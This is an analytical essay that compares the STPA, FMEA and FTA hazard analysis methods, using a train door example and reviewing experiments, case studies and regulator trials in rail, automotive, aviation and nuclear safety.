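Suppose a train stops at a red signal in a tunnel and a cable under a seat begins to smoulder. Smoke fills the carriage, but the ceiling stays cool, so the heat detector correctly reports no excessive heat. The controller receives no emergency signal, so it correctly keeps the door shut between stations. The passengers cannot get out, even though the actuator, the door and the position sensor are all working properly.

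The FMEA has no row for this. Its row for the emergency signal covers a broken wire, and this wire is intact. An experienced team member might still think of smoke, but the procedure doesn't prompt them to, because every row begins with a part that fails to do its job. Better software would not help, because the controller already does what its specification requires.

Smoke might appear on another team's worksheet. The ventilation system in *FMECA Assessment for Railway Safety Critical Systems* has to provide emergency ventilation during a fire, so a fan that stops should have a row there. But that row would start with the fan, and somebody would have to read the two worksheets together to see that the doors were shut at the time.

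The hand-operated release in the FMEA's last row could save the passengers, but the requirement doesn't guarantee this. The team asked for the release in case a motor broke at a platform, and one that only staff could unlock would meet the requirement as written.

In the STPA, the analyst has already listed the case where the controller does not give the "open" command on a stopped train in an emergency, and has to explain how that could happen. One explanation is that the controller receives no signal of an emergency. Thomas gives three reasons why a sensor might not report one: it has stopped working after years without an emergency, other gases such as battery fumes have overwhelmed it, or it is the wrong type for the emergency. A heat detector is the wrong type for a smoky carriage. The resulting requirements are to detect smoke and provide a manual emergency lever.

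This difference comes from two steps of STPA, listing hazards and questioning commands from a controller in good working order. The analyst needs both to find the smoke case. If H3 is not on the list, withholding "open" in a tunnel no longer leads to a listed hazard. In his own table, for example, Thomas marks doors that stay shut during a normal stop at a platform as "not hazardous" because inconvenience to passengers is not among his losses. If the analyst keeps H3 but looks only for failed parts, the analysis still misses the smoke case, since nothing has failed. The control structure matters less in this case, because it only has to show that something commands the door and that something informs the controller about emergencies.

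### What the component worksheet catches

Thomas draws failures and unsafe situations as two overlapping circles. A motor that breaks at an ordinary platform belongs only in the failure circle because it poses little danger, and the smoky carriage belongs only in the unsafe circle because nothing has failed. In the overlap, where a broken part endangers somebody, FMEA often gives more useful detail than STPA.

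One FMEA row from Pandey and colleagues covers a short circuit between the gate and drain of a transistor in the door control unit. The short circuit makes the unit read an input as off without reporting a failure. It can also destroy a component of the circuit that tests the input. The team rated this failure 5 each for severity, occurrence and detection, giving a product of 125, the maximum if all three scales have five points. As defences, they listed software that reads the input every two milliseconds, compares two separate channels, and shuts the unit down if the test fails twice in a row.

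In the STPA of the door, this failure fits under "the controller is told there is no emergency when there is one". Finding the transistor requires a circuit diagram and somebody who knows how transistors fail. Leveson and Thomas list the physical failures that could make a controller issue an unsafe command as failure of the controller, failure of its power supply, and "etc." A team could expand the "etc." into a full component worksheet, but it would then be doing an FMEA. Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes the causes found with STPA as a superset of those found with other techniques. For the door, that is plausible for categories of cause, but it is false for individual causes unless somebody does the extra component analysis.

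Layout problems are also hard to find from the control structure. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not normally show which components are close together or how a fire would spread. If the cable from the heat detector runs beside the cable to the door motor, one fire can cut both, but the diagram does not show this. FMEA is not much better at finding such problems because it normally considers one failure at a time, though its analysts do work from the design drawings.

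An omission in STPA can also carry over from one table to the next. Thomas lists the mistaken beliefs that could lead a controller to open the doors of a moving train, and the entry reads "Controller incorrectly believes train is moving", where "moving" should presumably be "stopped". The next table builds accident scenarios from these beliefs, and none of them involves a controller that believes a moving train is stopped, which is perhaps the most obvious way a working controller could cause someone to fall onto the track. An FMEA row for the speed sensor, with "reads zero while the wheels turn" as the failure mode, would have supplied the missing scenario. This is a simplified example in a thesis, so it is weak evidence of how often professional analysts make such mistakes.

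### Does STPA start from the design too?

Critics can fairly object that STPA does not begin outside the design, as this comparison has so far assumed. Its control structure is itself a model of the design, they can argue, so an analyst who works from it will inherit the design's gaps. Leveson and Thomas write that a system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and when a design already exists, they tell analysts to include its known controllers, commands and feedback in the diagram. Teikari adds that a thorough model may require comprehensive information about the design, and that the control structure can be difficult to draw if the analysts are new to the method or the design keeps changing.

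The analyst can test only the commands in the drawing. A team that draws the door controller but leaves out the ventilation will ask when "open" is unsafe, but not when "switch off the fans" is. The drawing also limits which situations the team considers. Thomas's variable for the train's position has two values, aligned with a platform and not aligned. Many platforms serve only one side of a train, so if the analyst takes "aligned" to describe the train rather than the particular door, opening the doors on the wrong side falls into a row marked safe. Thomas accepts the general point, writing that the procedure "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values".

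Two competent analysts can also start from different losses. An operator who counts delays as a loss will treat a door that stays shut at a platform as a hazard, but Thomas does not. The choice of system boundary also affects which hazards an analyst lists. Thomas's hazards are about doors because he is analysing a door system. An analyst responsible for the whole train might list "people breathe smoke" as a hazard, and then find that the safest response to many fires is to drive on to the next station before opening the doors.

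Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts define the losses and hazards before they draw the control structure, and that neither the losses nor the hazards may refer to individual components. The drawing can then start at a very abstract level, with one controller, one command and one thing to control, and gain detail as the design does. Later steps may reveal new hazards, which the analyst adds to the list.

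Thomas also has a stronger answer, which is to derive the variables from the hazards. H1 is about a person in the doorway, so a controller needs information about whether the doorway is clear, whatever sensors the designers have chosen. The analyst can then compare the information the controller needs with the information the design provides. Any difference is missing feedback, so the analyst finds the gap in the design instead of inheriting it.

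This reply answers the objection for anything that follows from a listed hazard. H3 would be on the list even if the train had no emergency signal, and the analyst would soon notice that the controller had no way to learn about a fire. An FMEA would have no row for the missing signal, because the signal would not be a component. The reply does not help with a loss that nobody listed, or with a hazard whose wording already reflects the boundary of the job. It also cannot guarantee that an analyst who reads "emergency" will think of smoke as well as heat. STPA does depend on a picture of the design, but later and in less detail than an FMEA of components does, and it provides a list of hazards to check the picture against.

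Leveson and Thomas also describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete". That may be true of the ways to get a command wrong, but the list of commands, situations or losses can still be incomplete. The categories have also changed with experience. Thomas reports that "applied too long" was missing from early uses of STPA and was added to the method in 2011, after he used his procedure to find unsafe commands that earlier analysts had missed.

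### FMEA on functions

Thomas notes that analysts can apply FMEA to a functional model as well as a physical one, and that the two often overlap in practice. Pandey and colleagues accept a design concept or an operational concept as an input, so a team can begin before anyone has chosen the parts.

Suppose the door team starts this early and lists "let passengers leave in an emergency" as a function. The obvious failure mode is that passengers cannot leave. When the team looks for causes, it could reasonably find a detector that responds only to heat. The resulting FMEA row would be very close to the STPA entry for "open" withheld in an emergency, and the team would have it before anybody had bought a heat detector.

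The result depends on where the list of functions comes from. A team that asks what passengers need from a door will probably include evacuation, and is doing informally what an STPA analyst does by listing losses. If the team instead copies the functions from the controller's specification, it will write "keep the door shut between stations unless the emergency signal is on", and the door in the smoke-filled carriage will be working as specified.

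## Experiments and case studies comparing the methods

Several researchers have compared the hazards people list for the same system when they use different methods. These comparisons bear on the weak claim that analysts who start from a design find some hazards less often. Analysts using STPA usually listed the most hazards, but it is less clear that this was because they started from harm.

### Twenty-one students and three systems

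In late 2014, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft system that warns pilots about other aircraft nearby, using a different method for each. Group A, for example, applied STPA to the door, FMEA to the brakes and FTA to the aircraft system. The other groups used the methods in a different order, so each system was analysed with all three. A strong group or an easy system should therefore not favour any one method.

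The students knew something about software in embedded systems, but typically rated their experience of safety analysis at 2 out of 5. They attended a one-hour lecture, then had two hours of training in each method and two hours to use it. At the end of each session the seven members of a group compared their lists and agreed on a common one. The experiment therefore produced only nine results, three for each method. The means were:

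| Method | Recall | Coverage of requirement types | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| FTA | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |

The paper's text gives lower coverage figures for FMEA (0.60) and FTA (0.30), but these are the medians from its results table.

Recall normally means the share of all the relevant items that someone finds. Nobody knows how many safety requirements anti-lock brakes should have. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore divided each count by the total that the groups reported with all three methods, so a requirement that every group missed did not lower anyone's score.

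The three recall figures also add up to exactly 1. That can happen only if no two groups working on the same system wrote the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a repeated requirement once for each list it was on. The second explanation seems more likely, since the groups had the same documents about the same train door. If so, "recall" means a method's share of the total output, and three groups that each found every possible requirement would have scored 0.33 apiece. The figures show that the STPA groups wrote more requirements, but not that the FMEA groups missed two thirds of the important ones.

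The STPA groups' share of the output was about 36% larger than the FMEA groups' share, but they also took 23% more time, so their lead per minute was only about 10%. They used nearly all of the two hours available and might have found more requirements with a third hour. The differences between the methods were statistically significant by the usual test, with p = 0.021 for STPA against FMEA. However, that test assumes independent scores, and these were not independent because they had to add up to 1, so each extra requirement on one list lowered the scores of the other two.

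Coverage is more relevant to blind spots because it measures how many kinds of requirement a group thought of. STPA scored 0.07 higher than FMEA on coverage, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either method's scores. The researchers sorted the requirements into types such as "missing input" and "missing feedback", partly using a classification of control flaws from a book by Leveson. This probably favored STPA, because its analysts work through much the same classification when they look for causes.

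FTA came last on both measures, although an analyst using it starts from a harmful event. If starting from harm made the difference, FTA should have beaten FMEA. FTA may have done worse because a fault tree gives beginners few prompts after they write down the top event, whereas FMEA and STPA both give them a table to fill in. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but it suggests that a method's prompts may matter as much as its starting point.

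### One collision avoidance system, two analysts

The case study in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) gave a much closer result. It covered a system that warns a driver of an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, a consultant with more than 20 years' experience in industry, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without looking at Sulaman's results. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

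Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA, and Beer found 21 with FMEA. When they matched the lists, they counted 13 hazards in common, 9 found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA, making 30 in all. A carmaker that relied on either list alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30.

Each list had hazards that the other lacked, so the longer one cannot replace the shorter, and the methods are hard to rank. Most of the unmatched hazards on both lists were software errors and component failures, even though advocates of STPA often present software as FMEA's weakness. STPA's clearest advantage was in hazards from interactions between components, where Sulaman's list had a couple that Beer's lacked and Beer's had no extra ones. Sulaman also described causes in more detail.

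Three of the hazards that only Sulaman found involve a car braking unnecessarily. They follow easily from asking what happens if somebody or something gives a command at the wrong time. Beer's unmatched hazards include failures to switch between automatic and manual braking, which shared the highest risk score on the worksheet. They also include an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors.

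It is surprising that the FMEA included this and the STPA did not, because an attacker is not a component. The reason is probably Beer's experience with security, since Beer had co-written a paper on security testing and gave the system's "trust boundaries" their own row. Because only one analyst used each method, it is impossible to tell how many of the differences came from the methods and how many from the analysts.

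The study is also a poor test of starting from harm. Sulaman began with an existing diagram of the system's functions, taken from patents and published descriptions, and checked its signals one at a time. The resulting hazards include "system dysfunction due to failure of object detection system", which breaks one of Leveson and Thomas's main rules by naming a component. An advocate of STPA could fairly object that its developers did not intend it to be used this way. The study was closer to a comparison of two design-derived analyses that used different prompts. But many engineers will also begin with whatever diagram they have, so the result may be a reasonable guide to what a company would get.

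### Estimating what both analysts missed

Two overlapping lists of hazards can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later take another. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

For the collision avoidance system, Beer's 21 hazards can serve as the second catch. Sulaman had already found 13 of them, or 62%. If Sulaman also found 62% of all the hazards there are, then 22 is 62% of the total, which gives

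N ≈ 22 × 21 / 13 ≈ 35.5

The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, so about five or six would remain undiscovered. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the case study. Even if all its assumptions hold, chance variation in the overlap gives the estimate a standard error of about 3.5 hazards.

The estimate also depends on how matches are counted. In the researchers' table, two of Sulaman's hazards each correspond to two of Beer's. Counting each of those pairs as one hazard gives 11 shared hazards, 11 found only by Sulaman and 8 found only by Beer. Beer's list then has 19 distinct hazards, the estimate becomes 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, and the number missed by both rises to 8.

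Some of the matches are also debatable. Beer listed errors from the radar and camera, while Sulaman listed incorrect input from the object detection system, which consists of the radar, the camera and some motion sensors. The researchers counted these as two separate hazards, each missed by one analyst. If they are the same hazard, the original overlap of 13 becomes 14 and the estimate falls to 33, with four missed. People working from the same two lists could therefore reasonably estimate anywhere from four to eight missed hazards.

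A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two analyses are independent, but Sulaman and Beer worked from the same description of the system. Suppose that description left out something responsible for ten more hazards, so neither analyst could have found them. The lists would still have 22 and 21 entries with 13 in common, and the estimate would still be 35.5, but the true total would be about 45.

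The same thing happens, less dramatically, when some hazards are merely hard for both analysts. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of all *N* hazards that the two analysts find. If they search independently, the expected overlap is *Npq*. If they tend to succeed and fail on the same hazards, the overlap is larger, at *N*(*pq* + *c*), where *c* is a positive number measuring that tendency. The estimate then comes out at about

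N × pq / (pq + c)

which is less than *N*. The more the analysts' blind spots coincide, the more complete their combined list appears.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one method is good at finding the hazards that the other is bad at finding, which makes *c* negative. STPA and FMEA may well differ like this to some extent. Both effects could be present in the collision avoidance study, and we can't separate them using the three numbers. I trust the estimate only as a rough count of the hazards that somebody could find from those documents.

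Both analysts may have missed at least one hazard. According to the system description, a driver who presses the brake pedal during automatic braking deactivates the system for that collision. A startled driver might press too gently and lose braking that the car would have provided. Neither analyst listed this hazard, and the researchers classified none of the listed hazards as human error. They suggest this may be because the system involves little human input. That explanation seems too generous, because the system can hand control back to a frightened driver at the last moment.

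### The wheel brakes in an aviation standard

A better-known comparison concerns ARP 4761, SAE's guidance on assessing aircraft safety, which includes a complete worked example about an aircraft's wheel brakes. In 2014, Leveson, Thomas and others at MIT analysed the same brakes with STPA and concluded that the standard's process had omitted hazards, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson published a version of the comparison in 2015 as *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*.

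*A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) traces the omissions to how ARP 4761 handles pilots and software. Analysts treat pilots mainly as people who limit the effects of a failure, so the pilots' own mistakes are outside the analysis. They also leave software out of the failure calculations and rely on its developers to follow a rigorous process. For the wheel brakes, this would exclude cases where the crew wrongly believes the automatic brakes are on, or where software releases the brakes exactly as specified but at a dangerous moment.

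Most of the resulting safety requirements are numerical. In one example from Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, the probability of unintended braking of all the wheels, once an aircraft is going too fast to abandon its takeoff, "shall be less than 5E-9 per flight", or five in a billion. This requirement starts from a harmful state and doesn't name a component, but engineers can show they have met it by adding up the failure rates of parts. If the software commands braking because of a situation that nobody considered, no part has failed and the sum doesn't change.

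Leveson adds that nobody can check such a figure until a loss occurs. The more lenient of two limits in Leveson's slides allowed the Boeing 787's batteries to catch fire at most once in ten million flight hours, but they caught fire twice in the first 50,000.

The MIT study started an argument among safety engineers. Fabre (2014) posted its conclusions to a mailing list under the title *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. Squair (2014) replied that the study compared STPA with only one worked example of the ARP 4761 process, and that other researchers had found problems with that example as early as 1999. The STPA analysis may therefore only have improved on a poor example of the older process.

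That is a good objection to the list of extra hazards, but it doesn't refute the whole study. Squair agreed with the MIT team that ARP 4761 concentrates on failures, and quoted its instruction to "clearly identify each failure condition". So a team that followed the standard perfectly, on a better example, would still be looking for failures.

Ladkin (2014), a professor at Bielefeld who works on accident analysis, was more sympathetic to the method of comparison. Ladkin considered it normal practice to rework a published example, though easy to generalise too far from one. Ladkin also thought the MIT team was right about the main issue, and wrote of the traditional methods, "They all miss stuff". As examples, Ladkin cited two airliners that pitched up or down without any command from their pilots, and argued that the usual techniques could never have revealed the faults responsible. But Ladkin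 did not think engineers needed to adopt a whole new theory of accidents. An easier improvement would be to add a completeness check to FMEA and FTA, which traditionally lack one.

Ladkin reports that engineers' standard retort to papers like the MIT study is that "every PhD student and hisher mother can enhance a technique", meaning that anyone can make a new method look good on an example of their choice. He answers that many papers showing omissions in traditional analyses are themselves evidence that traditional analyses have omissions. This seems right, but the same argument applies to STPA. In 2010 Daniel Jackson of MIT (not the Jackson of the zoo turnstile) took an example from one of Leveson's books and analysed it with Alloy, a language for checking models of software. According to Ladkin, Jackson found things that the STPA had not. A member of Ladkin's group then began another analysis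 of the same example and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

People who rework an example can read the earlier analysis first and have a reason to look for gaps in it, so they would probably find some with any competent method. To learn how much STPA contributed, the MIT team would have needed a control group of new engineers who analysed the same brakes again using ARP 4761. If that group had found half of the extra hazards, half of the apparent benefit of STPA would have come from repeating the analysis. The Stuttgart experiment and the collision avoidance study had no such control either.

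### A helicopter and a nuclear reactor

Comparisons with analyses of real equipment avoid the problem of a weak textbook example. Abrecht and colleagues, who include Leveson, applied STPA to the cockpit warnings for the electrical supply and flight controls on a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. Other engineers had already assessed the helicopter using ARP 4761 and a military safety standard. Abrecht and colleagues report that their analysis covered every hazard from the earlier assessment that concerned these two systems, and added many more.

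One addition concerns ice on the rotor blades. If a main generator fails while the blades need de-icing, the crew has to switch on a spare generator driven by a small auxiliary engine. The earlier assessment recorded that chafing could stop this engine from starting. With STPA, the team also considered the case where the engine works but the crew never switches it on. The crew might have seen and acknowledged the warning about the failed generator earlier in the flight, when there was no ice and no need for the spare. When ice formed later, nothing would remind them to turn it on. The example is convincing because it requires no equipment failure beyond the one everybody had already considered.

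The team also criticised the earlier assessment for rating failures one at a time. For instance, it rated a loss of external communications as "marginal". In 1994, friendly fire destroyed a Black Hawk and killed everyone on board, and investigators cited a loss of communication as an important cause. The rating may be right for most flights, but it gives engineers little reason to look for the exceptions.

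The helicopter study is less convincing as a measurement. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare all the results one to one, because the two analyses had different levels of detail. Part of the difference between the lists may therefore reflect how finely each team divided its causes. The same people also carried out the STPA and judged the comparison.

A nuclear case study gives a less favourable view of the value of finding extra hazards. The Darlington power station in Ontario was the first Canadian nuclear plant to use computers for its emergency shutdown systems, and its engineers had analysed those systems with FMEA and FTA. In a McMaster University master's thesis, *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, Song (2012) applied STPA to one shutdown function and compared the results with the original FMEA. The function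 shuts the reactor down when a measure of its neutron power exceeds a set limit.

Song began with two controllers: the computer that commands a shutdown, and a watchdog that commands one if the computer stops sending it regular signals. Either might fail to act when it should, or act when it shouldn't. Song then moved up a level, treated the operator as a controller of the computer, and found three more hazards: the operator might disable the shutdown function by mistake, forget to enable it again, or wrongly cancel a shutdown signal.

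Using STPA, Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than the FMEA team had. But Song called the additional ones "not significant", and they didn't change the original report's conclusions. Other safety analyses at the plant had already covered the additional information. The original FMEA is confidential, so outsiders cannot check which items Song dismissed or why. Song also studied only one function of one shutdown system, and marked some causes "to be decided" for lack of detailed documents. Still, Song was enthusiastic about STPA and had no obvious reason to play down its results.

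Darlington shows that other analyses in a project may cover what one FMEA omits. Nuclear engineers expect every analysis to have gaps, so they commission several. If a plant studies operator error separately, leaving operators out of its FMEA may do no harm. A small company whose only analysis is an equally good FMEA is in a much worse position.

### Who carried out the comparisons

Leveson claims in the same slides that analysts using STPA found more paths to accidents, at lower cost, in all evaluations and comparisons. The claim about cost does not fit the Stuttgart experiment, in which STPA took the longest, or the collision avoidance study, in which it took about as long as FMEA. The slides are undated and may be older than both studies.

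Sulaman and colleagues remark that the people who had earlier compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had usually helped to develop STPA. In one study they review, an MIT team analyzed a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans and listed 19 safety requirements missing from the two official documents. In another, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the researchers reported that STPA had found every cause in the original fault trees as well as others.

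When STPA's developers took part in a comparison, they generally reported that STPA found everything the older method had found and more. In the collision avoidance study, which they did not conduct, each analyst found hazards that the other had missed. The difference may reflect skill rather than bias, since Leveson's colleagues are probably better at STPA than most people, just as Beer was experienced in FMEA. But a company choosing a method must use its own staff, so the results of ordinary users are arguably more relevant to it.

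Some support for STPA comes from outside MIT. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) preferred it to functional hazard analysis for systems that combine several software-heavy parts. Functional hazard analysis is in one respect a stronger rival to STPA than an ordinary FMEA is, because analysts using it ask how a system's functions could go wrong and do not need a list of parts.

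A 2007 experiment gives more direct evidence about starting points. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, a method in which analysts take descriptions of people using a system and ask how each use could go wrong. Misuse cases were better for finding problems in how users interact with a system, at least when its requirements were already written as descriptions of use. FMEA was better for finding problems in a system's inner workings. Each method did best on the subject that its starting document described, which supports the weak claim about design-based analysis and an equivalent claim about analysis that begins with users.

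### Two teams and one document

If part of the benefit of a second method comes from taking a second look, a company might hope to save money by having two teams do the same FMEA. How much this helps depends on whether the teams make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic experiment on that question in 1986, and it was about programming. At the time, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. The calculations behind this idea assumed that the versions would fail independently.

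Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs, written separately by students at two American universities from a single specification, and ran all of them on a million test inputs. On average, each program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On a few inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once.

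Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students went wrong in the same places. Sometimes they made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. The students had not copied one another, and ambiguous wording in the specification does not explain all of the shared failures.

The experiment measured faults in programs, so it applies to hazard analysis only by analogy. For example, if two teams each miss 30% of a system's hazards and their mistakes are independent, both teams would miss the same 9%. If the second team instead misses 60% of the hazards the first team missed, that overlap rises to 18%.

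The analogy is probably too optimistic for a hazard that the shared document doesn't hint at. Knight and Leveson's programmers at least had a description of the problem they got wrong. Two teams with the same training may both lack the outside knowledge that would reveal the hazard. Switching one team from FMEA to STPA could help by changing the questions it asks, but it would not supply that knowledge.

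A company that can afford a second analysis would therefore benefit from choosing analysts with different knowledge as well as a different method. The second team could list losses and environment assumptions with pilots or mechanics before it reads the design documents. In the collision avoidance study, a driving instructor might have known things about how startled drivers use a brake pedal that a third analyst would not have learned from the same patents.

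## Trials against flaws hidden from the analysts

When two analysts produce different lists of hazards, nobody has a correct list to check them against. A flaw known to the organisers but hidden from the analysts provides part of that list. The organisers choose a real system that went wrong in service, give analysts the design from before the accident, and reveal what happened only after the analysts have handed in their results. Analysts can't work backwards from the accident, and they gain nothing by splitting one hazard into five.

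### Nuclear regulators look for missed flaws

In August 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) taught STPA to its staff to see whether they could learn it well enough to review companies' analyses. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59 people attended, from summer hires to engineers with more than 20 years' experience. Most of the programme was teaching, but it included exercises with hidden flaws.

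In the first workshop, each participant worked alone on the design of a real control system. For the later workshops, the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of two to eight and gave them two real systems from the nuclear industry. Professional teams had already analysed these systems by standard methods and missed flaws that later caused at least one event each. The participants did not know this, and they learned nothing about the systems' operating history until they had submitted their work.

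Every group found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Groups of about four or more people gave the most consistent results.

This is evidence against the strong claim that design-derived analysis cannot find certain hazards. The NRC's staff found these flaws using only descriptions of existing designs and what they already knew. The earlier teams seem to have missed them more because they didn't ask the right questions than because they lacked the right documents.

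It is hard to judge how difficult the flaws were, because Thomas and colleagues do not describe them and the training materials are copyrighted and restricted to participants. They also define a missed flaw generously, including flaws that the original teams had considered "only superficially". The workshop systems resembled the examples from the previous week's seminars, though they were harder. After four days of hearing how working equipment can cause accidents, participants probably had a fair idea of what to look for.

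### What the NRC's staff doubted

In the surveys, which drew 54 responses, the staff agreed unanimously that STPA would produce insights beyond those of the NRC's current processes. But they were more cautious in the section of the report they wrote themselves.

Their concern was a particular kind of application. Nuclear engineers often protect against unknown software errors through design diversity, which means backing up one system with another of a different kind, so that a single mistake is less likely to disable both. Suppose a company leaves out the diverse backup and argues that it doesn't need one because STPA has identified all the significant hazards. The staff listed six sources of uncertainty about such a case:

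- They had no experience of using STPA effectively on one, and did not know how much the result would depend on the analysts' competence.
- The NRC had no guidance for reviewing the analysis.
- It had no guidance for companies preparing one.
- It had no adequate criteria for judging the people who do this work at companies and their suppliers.
- The requirements given to the analysts might be ambiguous, and later design or coding might introduce new hazards.
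- Nobody had settled what other evidence would show that the finished system met the requirements STPA had produced.

The staff could therefore support adding STPA to existing reviews without accepting it as proof that a review was complete. A hidden-flaw trial supports only the addition, because it can show that a team found a flaw but not that no others remain.

### Aviation authorities repeat the exercise

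The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later sponsored a similar evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. The participants were about 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities (EASA and ANAC), the UN's aviation agency (ICAO) and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the standard methods well.

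The participants applied STPA in workshops and individual projects to real systems that had already been through standard assessment. The organisers then compared the participants' results and the earlier assessments' conclusions with safety events and weaknesses that had been discovered in operation, which neither set of analysts had known about. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the participants found safety-critical flaws in design, requirements, human interactions and operations that professional teams had overlooked.

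The report gives much less detail about the trials than about participants' opinions of them, which take up most of its appendices. It does not name the systems in the exercises, list the flaws or give the number of participants who found each one. A majority of participants answered every survey question, and agreement on each question was above two thirds. All participants reported that STPA was a stronger way to identify and document assumptions about people and automation, and that it added value beyond current practice. Most thought it would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably, but those problems were already well known by then.

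Another appendix summarises three FAA training classes. The staff who attended, about 70 in all, also thought the agency would benefit, though some expressed less certainty in written comments. One person called STPA "not something we would directly use on a project" as a regulator, but useful to know about.

The report also describes a case outside the exercises. In 2014, Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an airliner's engine control system that had already passed the usual assessments and reviews and flown for two years. The analysis revealed that a single cause could produce a catastrophic failure involving the engine, its controls, its sensors and the surrounding conditions. It also identified 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes.

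Other manufacturers' aircraft, or at least other aircraft types, then received systems that had the same intended functions but were developed without STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt report that both engines shut down unexpectedly on an aircraft with one of these systems, and later again with a system approved without STPA, "in exactly the way STPA predicted". The changes made after the second event matched solutions from the 2014 analysis.

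Predicting a failure before it happens is better evidence than finding a flaw that somebody has hidden, because nobody can leak the answer or choose an easy one. The late design changes also suggest that Rolls-Royce's engineers did not regard the findings as false alarms. But a long list of predictions is more likely than a short one to match a later event by chance. The engines that shut down also belonged to similar systems, not the one Rolls-Royce had analysed, and the account of how closely the events matched the predictions comes partly from Thomas's own earlier presentation.

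### The power industry's blind comparison

In the NRC and FAA exercises, STPA was the only method applied afresh. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation whose members include electricity companies, had earlier tried several methods on the same problem, after its members complained that traditional failure analysis worked less well than they wanted on digital controls. Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, presented the resulting 2013 study to an NRC advisory committee, and the transcript appears in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

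Torok told the committee that software containing faults can be safe if the rest of the plant is designed to cope with them. He also argued for using a top-down method such as FTA to decide where to apply a detailed FMEA. He guessed this might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages, though he added "I don't know".

One of EPRI's cases concerned high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a reactor in an emergency. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, describes it as a blind study to see which of several methods could identify the accident.

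Thomas and Van Houdt probably report the same trial. The outline fits, although they attribute it to a 2020 presentation by Thomas and do not mention EPRI. Separate teams of experienced practitioners applied STPA, FTA and FMEA to a cooling system without knowing about incidents that had happened after the real design went into operation. Only STPA identified the critical flaws, which included automation that was unsafe in certain conditions, unwritten assumptions about the operators and the environment, and faulty procedures.

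If this account is accurate, it is the best evidence from the trials, because practitioners of the older methods also had a chance to find the flaws. FTA starts from a harmful event too, yet it did poorly both here and in the Stuttgart student experiment, so STPA's advantage may come less from that starting point than from asking when a working controller's commands would be unsafe.

Thomas and colleagues cite EPRI's 2013 report as research independent of STPA's developers, but that description is doubtful. The NRC transcript lists John Thomas as one of the four people representing EPRI at the meeting, and he was extending STPA in a doctoral thesis that same year. The list does not show what he contributed to the comparison.

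### HAZCADS: putting STPA's findings into fault trees

EPRI concluded that no single method, including STPA, was adequate for digital hazards, as Williams and Clark (2019) report in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. They cite EPRI reports from 2015 and 2016, when EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories were judging methods against six criteria. These included describing the whole plant, finding new kinds of digital failure and ranking risks. Finding one accident is a narrower job, so the conclusion is compatible with STPA's success in the blind trial.

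STPA did well at finding new kinds of failure, and FTA was good at showing which combinations of events mattered. Sandia combined them in Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS). The analysts first gather information about the plant. They then draw an STPA control structure and list the unsafe control actions. They also build an ordinary fault tree, which they can do in parallel. They then insert each unsafe control action into the fault tree at the point where it could have the same effect as a broken part. For example, "controller tells the valve to open when it should stay shut" goes beside "valve fails open".

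Finally, they solve the enlarged tree for its cut sets, which are combinations of events that together cause the event at the top. They sort the cut sets by whether each contains only physical failures, only unsafe control actions, or both, but don't calculate probabilities.

Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a reactor's two steam generators. The loss they analysed requires both generators to fail. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the enlarged one had 256:

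| Contents of the cut set | Number |
|---|---|
| Physical failures only | 36 |
| Physical failures and unsafe control actions | 120 |
| Unsafe control actions only | 100 |

The increase looks like 220 discoveries, but the true number is probably much smaller. The figures are exactly what would result if each generator had 6 physical ways to fail and 10 digital ones. There would be 16 ways to lose each generator, and

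(6 + 10)² = 36 + 120 + 100 = 256

On this reading, STPA added 20 events, and the arithmetic of combining them did the rest.

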